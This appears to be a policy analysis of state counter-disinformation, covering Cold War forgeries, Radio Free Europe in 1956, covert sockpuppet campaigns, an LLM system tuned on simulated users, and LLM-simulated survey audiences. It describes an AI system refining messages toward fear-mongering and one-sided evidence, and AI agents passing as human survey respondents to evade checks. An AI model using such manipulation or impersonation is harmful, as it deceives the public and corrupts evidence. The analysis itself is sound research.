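The two papers' titles make their results look more contradictory than they are, because "generic" means something different in each. In the X experiment, the LLM saw only the hateful post, so its tailored replies were much like the generic baseline in the Reddit study. The Reddit study had no fixed warning to compare with, and its outcome measure was weaker. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that raters judged how likely a reply was to bring the toxic author back to civil conversation. The X experiment is better evidence on behaviour because it recorded what people who had posted hateful content did.

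Neither result applies neatly to states. A fixed warning about consequences may work when it seems to come from another user, but from a foreign ministry it would read as a threat. The more persuasive replies on Reddit required a system to read a person's past posts, and many people would call that surveillance if a government did it. Cima and colleagues warn that people may react badly to counterspeech that seems artificial, especially if they feel deceived.

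### Does a rebuttal spread the story?

Before 1981 American diplomats mostly left forgeries unanswered so as not to dignify them, but British propagandists hoped the targets of their own forgeries would respond. In April 1974 the IRD, the Foreign Office's covert propaganda department, forged a World Peace Council circular about the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, whom Moscow had just stripped of his citizenship. The council had kept quiet about him so as not to contradict its professed support for intellectual freedom. It now had to deny the circular, which drew attention to its silence. According to Cormac, in *UK “Black” Productions*, the department was delighted that the denial reached more people than the forgery.

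The department's files contain a similar case from December 1966. Another Soviet front quickly denounced a statement forged in its name that condemned China's Cultural Revolution, but newspapers in the Congo and Ceylon picked up the forgery anyway. In both cases the forgery contained something broadly true that the victim did not want to discuss. Moscow did see China as a threat, and the council had said nothing about Solzhenitsyn. A denial is most likely to help the forger when the embarrassing part is accurate. When a story is entirely false, the risk is that the denial introduces it to new people.

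Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested that risk in *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* (2020). In three experiments with 1,718 people, some participants read corrections of claims they had never encountered. A week later, they held no stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. This is reassuring about people who read a correction properly, but less so about a rebuttal sent to millions, where even a tiny rate of misunderstanding affects many people.

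| | People who had heard the story | People who had not |
|---|---|---|
| See the rebuttal | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Believed the story beforehand | 20,000 | 0 |
| Effect of the rebuttal | 30% of believers give it up | 1 person in 500 comes away believing it |
| Change in number of believers | −6,000 | +10,000 |

The rebuttal persuades nearly a third of the people who believe the story, yet the story still ends up with 4,000 more believers. An experiment with 1,718 people could not detect an error as small as one in 500. So a government should answer a story mainly where it is already circulating. AI can help by monitoring posts to show where a story has spread, and a chatbot can be limited to discussing the story with people who bring it up. But AI also makes text easy to produce, which tempts officials to post the rebuttal everywhere.

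### Hungary, 1956

On 23 October 1956 students demonstrated in Budapest, the security police fired on them, and the protest became a national revolt against communist rule. Soviet troops intervened, paused, and then began crushing the revolution on 4 November. Radio Free Europe broadcast to Hungary almost round the clock. Critics have accused it ever since of urging Hungarians to fight and promising them Western help that never came.

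In December William Griffith, the station's policy adviser in Munich, finished a review of 308 programmes, about 70 per cent of the Hungarian service's non-news broadcasts in the month from 23 October. He graded 171 of them A or B, 81 C and 56 D or F. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Johnson (2006) describes the worst as full of emotion, preaching and unsupported opinion, but finds that only four clearly broke the station's policy. Three gave tactical military advice. The fourth was a press review on 4 November whose editor, Zoltan Thury, ended a report on Western reactions by saying that "a practical manifestation of Western sympathy" was expected at any hour. A few days earlier, a freelance contributor had explained on air how to make a Molotov cocktail.

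Four breaches in 308 programmes is about 1.3 per cent, but the figure depends on what counts as a breach. Griffith did not count the many personal attacks on Imre Nagy, the reforming communist prime minister, although the station's guidance was to take no side for or against individual leaders. Johnson, who spent nearly half his career at the stations but had nothing to do with them in 1956, is frank about such failures and thinks Griffith should have counted the attacks.

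The CIA also cleared the station of the main charges. In *Review of Radio Free Europe Hungarian Broadcasts*, a memorandum to the agency's director, Allen Dulles, Meyer (1956) concluded that the programmes had neither incited the revolution nor promised outside military intervention. The CIA was secretly funding the station, so it was not a neutral judge. But the West German government borrowed the recordings for its own review, and Chancellor Adenauer announced that the station had not promised armed support, but that some remarks were open to misinterpretation.

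Researchers working for Radio Free Europe interviewed 1,000 Hungarian refugees in Austria after the 1956 revolution. Nine in ten had listened to foreign radio during the revolution, and 81 per cent of those had listened to Radio Free Europe frequently. Half of the refugees felt that the American stations had made it sound as if the United States would go to war for Hungary. Refugees are not typical, and people who had just lost a revolution had reason to feel misled. Some may also have confused stations. Radio Madrid, staffed by right-wing exiles, told Hungarians that Western volunteers were massing on the border, and jamming at times made it hard to tell stations apart. Even so, the result is more credible because Radio Free Europe commissioned the survey and was embarrassed by the findings.

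One press review cannot explain what half of the refugees believed. Johnson's explanation is more troubling, because it blames accurate programmes for leaving a false overall impression. The station correctly reported that 5,000 people had marched for Hungary in Cleveland, that Dublin was collecting food and medicine, and that the American ambassador was pressing Hungary's case at the United Nations. RFE/RL's *RFE and the Hungarian Revolution* (2016) adds that the tone of some commentaries, and the mere existence of the broadcasts, led listeners to expect intervention.

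Listeners needed to be told plainly that no army would come. Radio Free Europe's staff had known this since March, when internal guidance told them that no Western military action to free Eastern Europe was in prospect. Johnson argues that the station could not speak for Washington, and that it could have broadcast such a message clearly only if Western leaders had said it first. Maurice Latey, who ran the BBC's European services, did not wait for them to do so. He told listeners in English and Hungarian that Britain could not intervene because that would mean world war, and so it "cannot encourage one man to shed his blood". A station could evidently say this without abandoning its sympathy for the rebels.

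Nobody knows how many people kept fighting, or died, because of what they heard. The historian Johanna Granville argues that the broadcasts also helped provoke the Soviet crackdown. Johnson replies that she shows only that certain broadcasts and Soviet decisions came close together in time, and that the extensive Soviet records of Moscow's decision-making hardly mention Radio Free Europe.

Radio Free Europe had sound written rules but no means of enforcing them. The head of the Hungarian service was ill, and his senior editors, who should have restrained the others, wrote the worst scripts. Only one of the American managers in Munich spoke Hungarian. The translators who might have checked the programmes were busy translating broadcasts from rebel stations inside Hungary. On 2 November, headquarters in New York complained for the first time about the attacks on Nagy. The next day, a few hours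 before the Soviet assault, it ordered managers to check scripts in advance. The station's Polish service showed discipline and restraint during Poland's crisis that October, and Radio Liberty confined its Russian service to news reports despite staff objections.

Early in 1957 the station dismissed 13 people from the Hungarian service and replaced its director. Over the following years it adopted firmer rules. Broadcasters would report the range of opinion about political leaders without taking sides. They would avoid emotional language and tactical advice, report events without telling people what to do, and not relay calls for violence, even genuine ones from inside the country. Managers discussed the important scripts beforehand during a crisis and reviewed more of the output afterwards. They did not try to approve every script because they thought this was impractical and likely to ruin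 the programmes.

When Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the station did not broadcast the occasional Czechoslovak calls for violent resistance, even after Western newspapers had printed them. Johnson judges that the system worked well then and again during the Polish crisis of 1980–81. Both were easier tests, because neither country was in an armed uprising when the station had to decide what to say.

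### What happens when someone exposes the sender?

Between 1951 and 1975 the IRD ran about 350 operations that used forgeries or invented organisations. One invented organisation, the International Committee for the Investigation of Communist Front Organisations, claimed to have offices from Stockholm to Dakar and issued at least 20 bulletins, usually in batches of 500 to 1,000 copies. Cormac finds that most claims in this material were broadly accurate, although all the sources were false.

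Officials planned for the possibility that someone would spot a forgery. The publicity could even help if the target blamed somebody else. They gave one forged Soviet booklet slight Chinese touches so that Moscow would blame Beijing if it discovered the fake. In 1965 a leaflet attributed to an invented pro-Chinese group in Kenya backed the opposition politician Oginga Odinga. President Kenyatta blamed the Chinese, the Chinese called it a forgery, and Odinga suspected the CIA.

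People usually suspected the CIA, so exposure did Britain little measurable harm. But some of the harm fell on others. In 1967 the KGB noticed a rise in anti-Soviet propaganda, blamed "the USA and other imperialist states", and launched covert operations to discredit American policy. That year the department also forged a statement by the Soviet news agency Novosti that blamed Egypt for its defeat by Israel. *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* covered the resulting row, so British and American readers read about a quarrel that a British office had created.

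The department's conduct in India shows how much it feared being caught by a friendly government. Indian officials wanted British help with disinformation against China, but the British hesitated because the work might reveal what they were already doing in India. When the Indians grew suspicious of one supposedly Chinese document, the local MI5 officer recognised it as British. After taking advice from London, the officer denied all knowledge of it and offered to help the Indians check whether it was genuine.

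The gains were modest. By the department's own records, only about one operation in ten produced any reaction in the press. Welser, the official who ran the section, insisted that forgeries often did unseen damage. He may have been right, but he had reason to say so even if the programme had no results. The files became public only in 2019 and 2020, long after most of the people the department had deceived could react. They show how well it hid its work, but they can't be used to judge how much harm exposure would have done.

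Covert American messaging has been exposed sooner. In August 2022 *Unheard Voice*, a report by the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, analysed accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for promoting American interests under false identities, mostly in Central Asia and the Middle East. Some had AI-generated profile pictures. The Twitter data covered 146 accounts and almost 300,000 tweets over about ten years. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, which implies roughly 6,000 retweets in total. Only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the two most popular accounts in the Twitter data openly declared a connection to the American military.

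Meta later said that people associated with the American military were behind the network it had removed, and the Pentagon reviewed its covert information work after the exposure. Some of the fake accounts had shared articles from VOA and RFE/RL. The broadcasters had done nothing wrong, but readers who learned that the articles had reached them through fake accounts would have a new reason to doubt both outlets.

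In June 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had run a secret campaign against Chinese vaccines from spring 2020 to mid-2021. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos and attacked the quality of Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, which was the first vaccine the Philippines received in quantity. For Muslim audiences elsewhere, the campaign spread the claim that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatine.

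This case could combine exposure with dangerous action, since people who believed the posts might have refused a vaccine during a pandemic. Reuters counted the accounts but not their readers, and nobody has measured how many people the posts dissuaded. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the 114 million people in the Philippines were fully vaccinated, but supplies were short and a scandal over a dengue vaccine had already damaged public confidence. The Pentagon later admitted to the Philippine government that it had made missteps. Even if the posts changed nobody's mind, American officials now find it harder to accuse others of health disinformation, the way the Active Measures Working Group did over the AIDS rumour.

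These covert campaigns risk more than they gain. The fake accounts of 2022 had almost no audience while they were secret, but news organisations around the world covered their exposure. Britain's IRD was lucky that the CIA took the blame, but Washington cannot benefit from the same luck.

### What AI changes

Counter-messaging that uses AI is still unlikely to entrench a false belief, and AI may help a government avoid spreading one. But AI makes it more likely that messages will provoke dangerous action or that the campaign will be exposed, mainly because there are more messages and they are hard to check.

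The Hungarian service broadcast around 440 programmes that month apart from the news, or about 14 a day. With enough Hungarian speakers, the managers could have read them all. Suppose a government's chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a day and breaks policy in about 0.013 per cent of them, a hundredth of the Hungarian service's rate. That is still 13 breaches a day, or nearly 400 a month. Checking one day's conversations at a minute each would take about 1,700 hours, a full day's work for more than 200 people. Each breach would at first reach one person instead of a nation, but that person could spread it by posting a screenshot.

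A government could have a second AI check every reply before it goes out. This would probably have caught the Molotov cocktail and the military advice, but it might well have approved the reports from Cleveland and Dublin, because they were accurate. In Hungary the danger came from the combined effect of the messages, which a checker that reviews one message at a time cannot detect. Someone would have to regularly assess what the audience expects the government to do, and tell people plainly if that expectation is wrong.

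Chatbots make this problem worse, because a radio station could avoid saying whether help was coming, but a person in a besieged city would ask a chatbot directly. An LLM instructed to be warm and supportive might offer vague hope, the worst answer it could give. It cannot properly promise or refuse help until its government has decided which to do. Officials would therefore need to agree on an answer as blunt as Latey's before a crisis, and set a rule that the system switches to plain news once fighting starts, as Radio Liberty did.

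AI also removes the accidental safeguard of having separate staff for each language. In 1956 the Polish service stayed calm while the Hungarian service lost control, because different people ran them. If one model writes in 40 languages, a bad instruction or faulty update can affect all of them on the same day. But an LLM doesn't have the grief that exiled staff had to overcome, and managers can correct its errors in every language just as quickly.

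The time it took to make a fake used to limit covert work. The IRD spent months on a forgery and had to match letterheads, envelopes and even staples, which helps to explain why it averaged only about 14 operations a year. An LLM can invent a student movement in minutes, with a manifesto and a hundred members who argue with one another. More fakes mean more chances of discovery, and each discovery helps governments dismiss genuine protesters as foreign inventions. In 1968 the IRD invented a radical student committee to stir up trouble at a youth festival in Bulgaria, and local newspapers correctly accused the committee of "subversion on behalf of imperialist intelligence".

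Counter-messaging can also spread doubt without any exposure. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones. An evaluation that measured only belief in the falsehood would miss this loss and record a success. The problem matters more as AI makes it easier to repeat warnings every day. General distrust does the most harm to a government whose own case rests on the facts, and it helps propagandists who only want people to give up on the truth.

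## How could a state tell whether its AI messaging works?

Officials running an AI messaging campaign can count what they sent and who saw it. They can also try to find out what people then believed, what people did, and how the adversary reacted. Each of these is harder to measure than the one before, but is better evidence that the campaign worked.

| Measure | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
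| Output | Posts written, languages covered | Whether anyone saw them |
| Views | Impressions, weekly reach | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| Belief | Survey answers from people who did and did not get the message | Whether the change lasts or affects what people do |
| Behaviour | Sharing or deleting a post, voting, getting vaccinated | Why people acted |
| Adversary's response | Dropping a story, jamming, switching outlets | Whether the campaign caused it |

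Government programmes have mostly published counts of output and views. The State Department sent out 14,000 copies of the Active Measures Working Group's first report, but nobody surveyed the readers. USAGM publishes the weekly audience of its broadcasters. The public record on governments' AI tools consists mainly of contracts, purchase requests and announcements, which contain no results. Output is an especially poor measure for AI messaging because an LLM can write a million posts for very little money, so the number of posts is no longer even a measure of effort.

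*Countering Disinformation Effectively*, a policy guide, recommends that democracies try a mixture of countermeasures and shift resources as they learn. A government that counts only posts and views will not learn which countermeasures changed anyone's mind.

Surveys of belief also need care, because correcting a fact may not change the wider opinion. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024) reports on tests of fact-checks of pro-Kremlin claims, run in late 2022 in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Estonia. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate overall, mainly because of gains in Russia and Ukraine, but did not change which side people supported. Whether that counts as success depends on whether a ministry wanted accurate beliefs or support for Ukraine, so officials should choose the goal before they see the results.

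To measure an adversary's response, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, did this for the EU's 2022 ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. They compared Twitter users who had been connected to the outlets with users who had not, inside and outside the EU. Pro-Russian output fell by 21.7 per cent among the connected EU users, and other suppliers did not make up for the drop. The study examined a ban rather than messaging, but a similar comparison could show whether a rebuttal campaign reduces hostile posting or only moves it elsewhere.

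### A system that writes and tests its own messages

Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Waseda University in Tokyo built an AI system for countering Russian narratives. Their paper, *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026), describes the system in enough detail to check how they measured success.

The researchers began with about 10,000 English-language tweets and reduced them to three common claims, one of which was that Russia was freeing Ukraine from neo-Nazi influence. They then had an LLM answer each claim using every combination of 13 rhetorical techniques and 10 writing styles, which gave 390 messages of up to 35 words. Five politics students at Waseda compared the messages in pairs and chose which was more convincing, which stirred stronger emotions and which people were more likely to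 share.

| Aim | Best technique | Best style |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Repetition | Emotional |
| Emotional engagement | Fear-mongering | Empathic |
| Sharing | Card stacking (showing only the evidence for one side) | Metaphorical |

The evidence for these winners is thin. The students made 2,550 comparisons, so each of the 130 combinations appeared in only about 39. If all 130 were equally good, the top scorer would probably still win around 70 per cent of its comparisons by luck. The researchers' statistical method discounts weak patterns, which reduces the risk of mistaking luck for quality but doesn't remove it. Agreement among the five students' rankings was only 0.33 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), although the researchers point out that such sparse comparisons make agreement look lower than it is.

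In the next stage, the system adapted its messages to 20 Russian narratives. It used 18 simulated users, each an LLM imitating a real pro-Russian account on X. For each one, the LLM received a summary of the account's history, ten of its tweets and, for contrast, ten tweets by other pro-Russian users. The system then refined the messages in a loop.

1. A generator wrote a message against one narrative.
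2. The 18 simulated users scored it from 0 to 100 and listed its good and bad points.
3. Another LLM condensed their comments into five good points and five bad points for each aim.
4. A "manager" LLM rewrote the generator's instructions, and the loop began again.

The loop stopped after 25 rounds, or after eight without improvement.

The researchers checked the simulated users' scores against the judgments of two of the original students. At first the students agreed with the scores only about persuasiveness, and only when the scores were far apart. They also complained of bad grammar, incoherent metaphors and misused emojis. The researchers then told the system to write naturally and repeated the check with 480 pairs of messages. This time the students preferred the refined message to the unrefined one in 81 to 84 per cent of cases. Some of that preference may come from the instruction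 to write naturally, which applied only to the refined messages.

In the final test, the simulated users rated the Russian narratives, either alone or with a counter-narrative. An LLM with no special refinement wrote some of the counter-narratives as a baseline.

| Rating of the Russian narrative (0–100) | Alone | With an ordinary LLM's reply | With a refined reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 91.4 | 57.0 | 49.8 |
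| Emotional engagement | 87.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 |
| Likelihood of being shared | 87.8 | 58.9 | 39.2 |

### What the fall from 91 to 50 means

The ordinary LLM produced about 83 per cent of the fall in persuasiveness (34 of 42 points). Refinement added about 7 points on the main measure, but had a larger effect on emotion and sharing.

This final test used only simulated users, and their instructions probably exaggerated the fall. Those who saw a reply had to score the claim "taking into account the additional arguments". People scrolling through X get no such instruction, and many would ignore the reply or mock it.

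The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In the human experiments, a whole conversation lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12 to 17 points. Here, one short message lowered a claim's score by 42 points among users the researchers had picked for their strong commitment to the Russian side. The two scales measure different things, but real propagandists are very unlikely to be so much easier to persuade than ordinary believers.

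Kronfeld and colleagues tested how well the simulated users imitated the real ones. They showed each simulated user ten unseen tweets and asked which ones its real counterpart had written, and 86 per cent of the answers were right. That is impressive because all the accounts took the same side in the war. The result shows that the LLM had learned how a person writes, but not that it knew what would change that person's mind. The researchers also switched from Claude to Gemini for the final test, so the results for the refined messages were not due only to the quirks of one model.

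Kobayashi, one of the Waseda researchers, had earlier run experiments on real people that suggest the opposite. In an online experiment described in Kobayashi's annual report for 2023, *Social Transformation Technologies to Increase the Resilience of Democracy*, participants saw both an undemocratic narrative and a mainstream one, and the undemocratic one was more persuasive.

The system also did not optimise for accuracy, and nobody checked individual messages for it. The researchers argue that a message written to refute a specific claim has less room for invention. They ran automated checks for toxicity, insults, threats and offensive language, which cannot detect false statements. On these checks, the refined messages scored about as well as replies written by trained staff of non-governmental organisations.

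One refined message about Russia's 2014 referendum in Crimea includes the line "This stolen land bleeds; its pain a visceral wound echoing ancestral screams." It gives no reason to doubt the vote, such as the presence of Russian troops. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on real people, rebuttals without facts did much worse. Simulated users may have steered this system towards a style that works badly on human readers. If the style does work, a government using it would be relying on fear and one-sided evidence, and could lose trust once someone noticed.

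### The test on real users

The same team went on to test the messages on X. In *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine*, Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues describe software that finds pro-Russian posts in English soon after they appear and randomly assigns each to receive either an AI-written reply or none. The researchers then compare the likes, reposts and views on the two groups of posts. The experiment was due to end on 15 January 2026, but by early December the team did not appear to have published any results.

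Random assignment makes this a much better test than the simulation because, apart from the reply, the two groups of posts should differ only by chance. The test could also show whether replying backfires. If X's software treats a reply as a sign of interest, the rebuttal might get the Russian post more views.

View counts are very uneven, as the Rybar tweets showed, so one viral post could decide which group has the higher average. The experiment therefore needs many posts, or an analysis that gives extreme ones less weight. It also measures how far a post spreads, not whether readers believed it less, and some of the likes may come from automated accounts that no argument can influence.

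### Can an LLM stand in for an audience?

A government might accept these limits and still want a simulated audience for early tests, because it is cheap and can represent people pollsters cannot reach. Radio Liberty could not poll its listeners at home either, but the MIT team's computer model reweighted interviews with real travellers. An LLM playing a Russian pensioner answers from patterns in its training text, with no interview to draw on unless someone supplies one.

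Simulated respondents do well at some tasks. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which an LLM-based method reproduced people's product rankings with about 90 per cent of the reliability people show when asked twice. It also cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed evidence.

Predicting how much a message will change people is closer to what a government needs. GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments correlated at 0.81 with the real effects, which sounds excellent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish*, looked at the same predictions more closely. They counted a prediction as a match if it was reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of the human result. (A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. If it is 25 points, 0.2 is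 5 points.)

GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects. Always guessing that a message had no effect would have matched 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58, because most real messages have small effects. GPT-4 had some predictive ability, since it matched 16 effects that the guess of zero missed, and luck would have produced only one or two. But its estimates of size were poor until the researchers rescaled them using results from human experiments. Its error was 10 per cent smaller than that of always guessing zero before the rescaling, and 66 per cent smaller afterwards.

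Newer models can instead underestimate effects. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate participants in two published experiments that told people how many others cared about climate change. This information shifted beliefs about what others thought by 0.065 standard deviations in the simulation and 0.351 among the real participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses a common proposal to use LLMs to rank messages rather than estimate the size of their effects, and warns that the rankings will be coarser than they look. A coarse ranking would still help a ministry cut 390 drafts to 20 before it paid for a human test.

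Simulated populations also miss some kinds of people. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six LLMs answer 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They measured the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one, on a scale where 1 means the simulation covers people as well as another human sample would, and higher is worse. The LLMs scored 1.20 to 1.37. A crude method that drew each answer separately from the real survey results did better, at 1.16 and 1.25, though it had the advantage of using those results. A simulation can easily miss people with unusual combinations of views, and they may include those a campaign could persuade or provoke.

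### Foreign and repressed audiences

Most of these checks used Americans, whom LLMs' training text covers well. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared simulated and real answers to 42 questions in 30 European Social Survey countries. The simulated answers ranked the countries moderately well, with a typical correlation of 0.44, but averaging the real results from neighbouring countries was more accurate for 41 of the 42 questions. For individuals, the simulated and real answers were almost uncorrelated, at 0.03 or less.

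Adding the country's name to a person's age and sex raised the typical correlation from −0.03 to 0.52, and further details brought no consistent gain. The LLM seems to have answered from a general idea of each country. It ranked countries backwards on some questions until Wang labelled the ends of the answer scale in words. Both models were small, so a leading model might do better, but a ministry would have to show that for its own audience.

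Simulation accuracy also differs within countries. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites work in Singapore where simulation was most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Chinese and American models on surveys from both countries. DeepSeek-V3 simulated American opinion best on abortion, largely because it was better at simulating Democrats and liberals.

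The language in which LLMs are asked about Russia gives some indication of public opinion. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57, across 35 countries, between how far LLMs leaned towards Russia in a country's language and how favourably its people viewed Russia. That accounts for about a third of the variation between countries, and the LLMs' scores cannot be read as percentages of the public. The choice of model also matters, sometimes in unexpected ways. In *Friend or Foe* (2026), a model tuned for Russian gave more support to factual positions on disputed topics than one tuned for Ukrainian.

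Repression makes it harder to check a simulation, because people may hide their views from pollsters. Researchers run surveys in Russia, China and Iran, and *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) cites recent evidence that people there conceal less than many scholars assume. But where people conceal their views, a simulation that matched the survey perfectly would reproduce the concealment. The Polish regime's polls showed a collapse in Radio Free Europe's audience under martial law, and an LLM trained to match those polls would have shown the same collapse.

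At least one government has paid for research on this method. For a ministry programme against false information, the New Domain Security Research Institute (2026), in *Global Meta-Analysis and Domestic Testing*, simulated Japanese respondents and tested several countermeasures on them. The results varied with the model, the method and the information given to the model. Some countermeasures seemed to work on average but backfired in some groups. The institute concluded that nobody yet has enough human data to judge whether such simulations are accurate.

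### How many people a real test needs

A government can test a message properly by showing it to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then asking both the same questions. The difficulty is size. Imagine a message that lowers belief in a false story by 2 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25. The researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect that is not there, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is. Standard tables turn those two choices into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of people in each group is

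2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 2² = 2,450.

The test therefore needs about 4,900 people in all. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

| True change in belief | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 100 |
| 5 points | About 390 |
| 2 points | 2,450 |
| 1 point | 9,800 |
| 0.22 points | About 200,000 |

The last row is the average change in the earlier example, where only 2 per cent of believers complete a conversation with a government's chatbot. Almost no survey could detect a change that small. A cheaper test would randomise only the people who open the chatbot, giving half of them a conversation on another subject. Detecting the 11-point fall assumed in that example would take only about 80 people in each group, but the result would apply only to people who choose to talk to a government chatbot.

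Asking people the same question before the campaign also reduces the number of people needed. If the earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, the number needed in each group falls from 2,450 to about 880. If 40 per cent of people cannot be reached a month later, the original design needs about 4,100 in each group at the start.

Simulation does not remove the need for such a study. By Shao and colleagues' formula, it takes a human experiment with more than about 850 people per group to confirm that a simulated effect is within 2 points of the real one, even if the simulation is exactly right.

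Survey fraud is a newer problem. Wang notes that AI agents can now pass as human respondents and evade the usual quality checks. A hostile state could use them to make a campaign look ineffective, and people who answer surveys for money could use them to save time. Either would make an online survey unreliable, even one with a large sample.

A ministry has the means to do all of this. Arbuzova, Berlin and Olofsgård (2026), in *Russian Disinformation in Kenya*, registered a survey experiment in August with about 5,000 people. It compares the effects of different warnings about misleading content on how credible people find that content, whether they would share it and what they think of the countries involved. A state could also ask about true stories and trust in the sender, to detect the general scepticism that warnings can cause.

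Testing several messages at once is worth the extra cost, because experts are poor at predicting which ones will work. Minson, Erlich and colleagues ran field experiments on messages meant to get past authoritarian censorship and propaganda. Most of the expert-designed messages did no better than the controls, but the best one nearly doubled engagement with a video, and did so again six months later.
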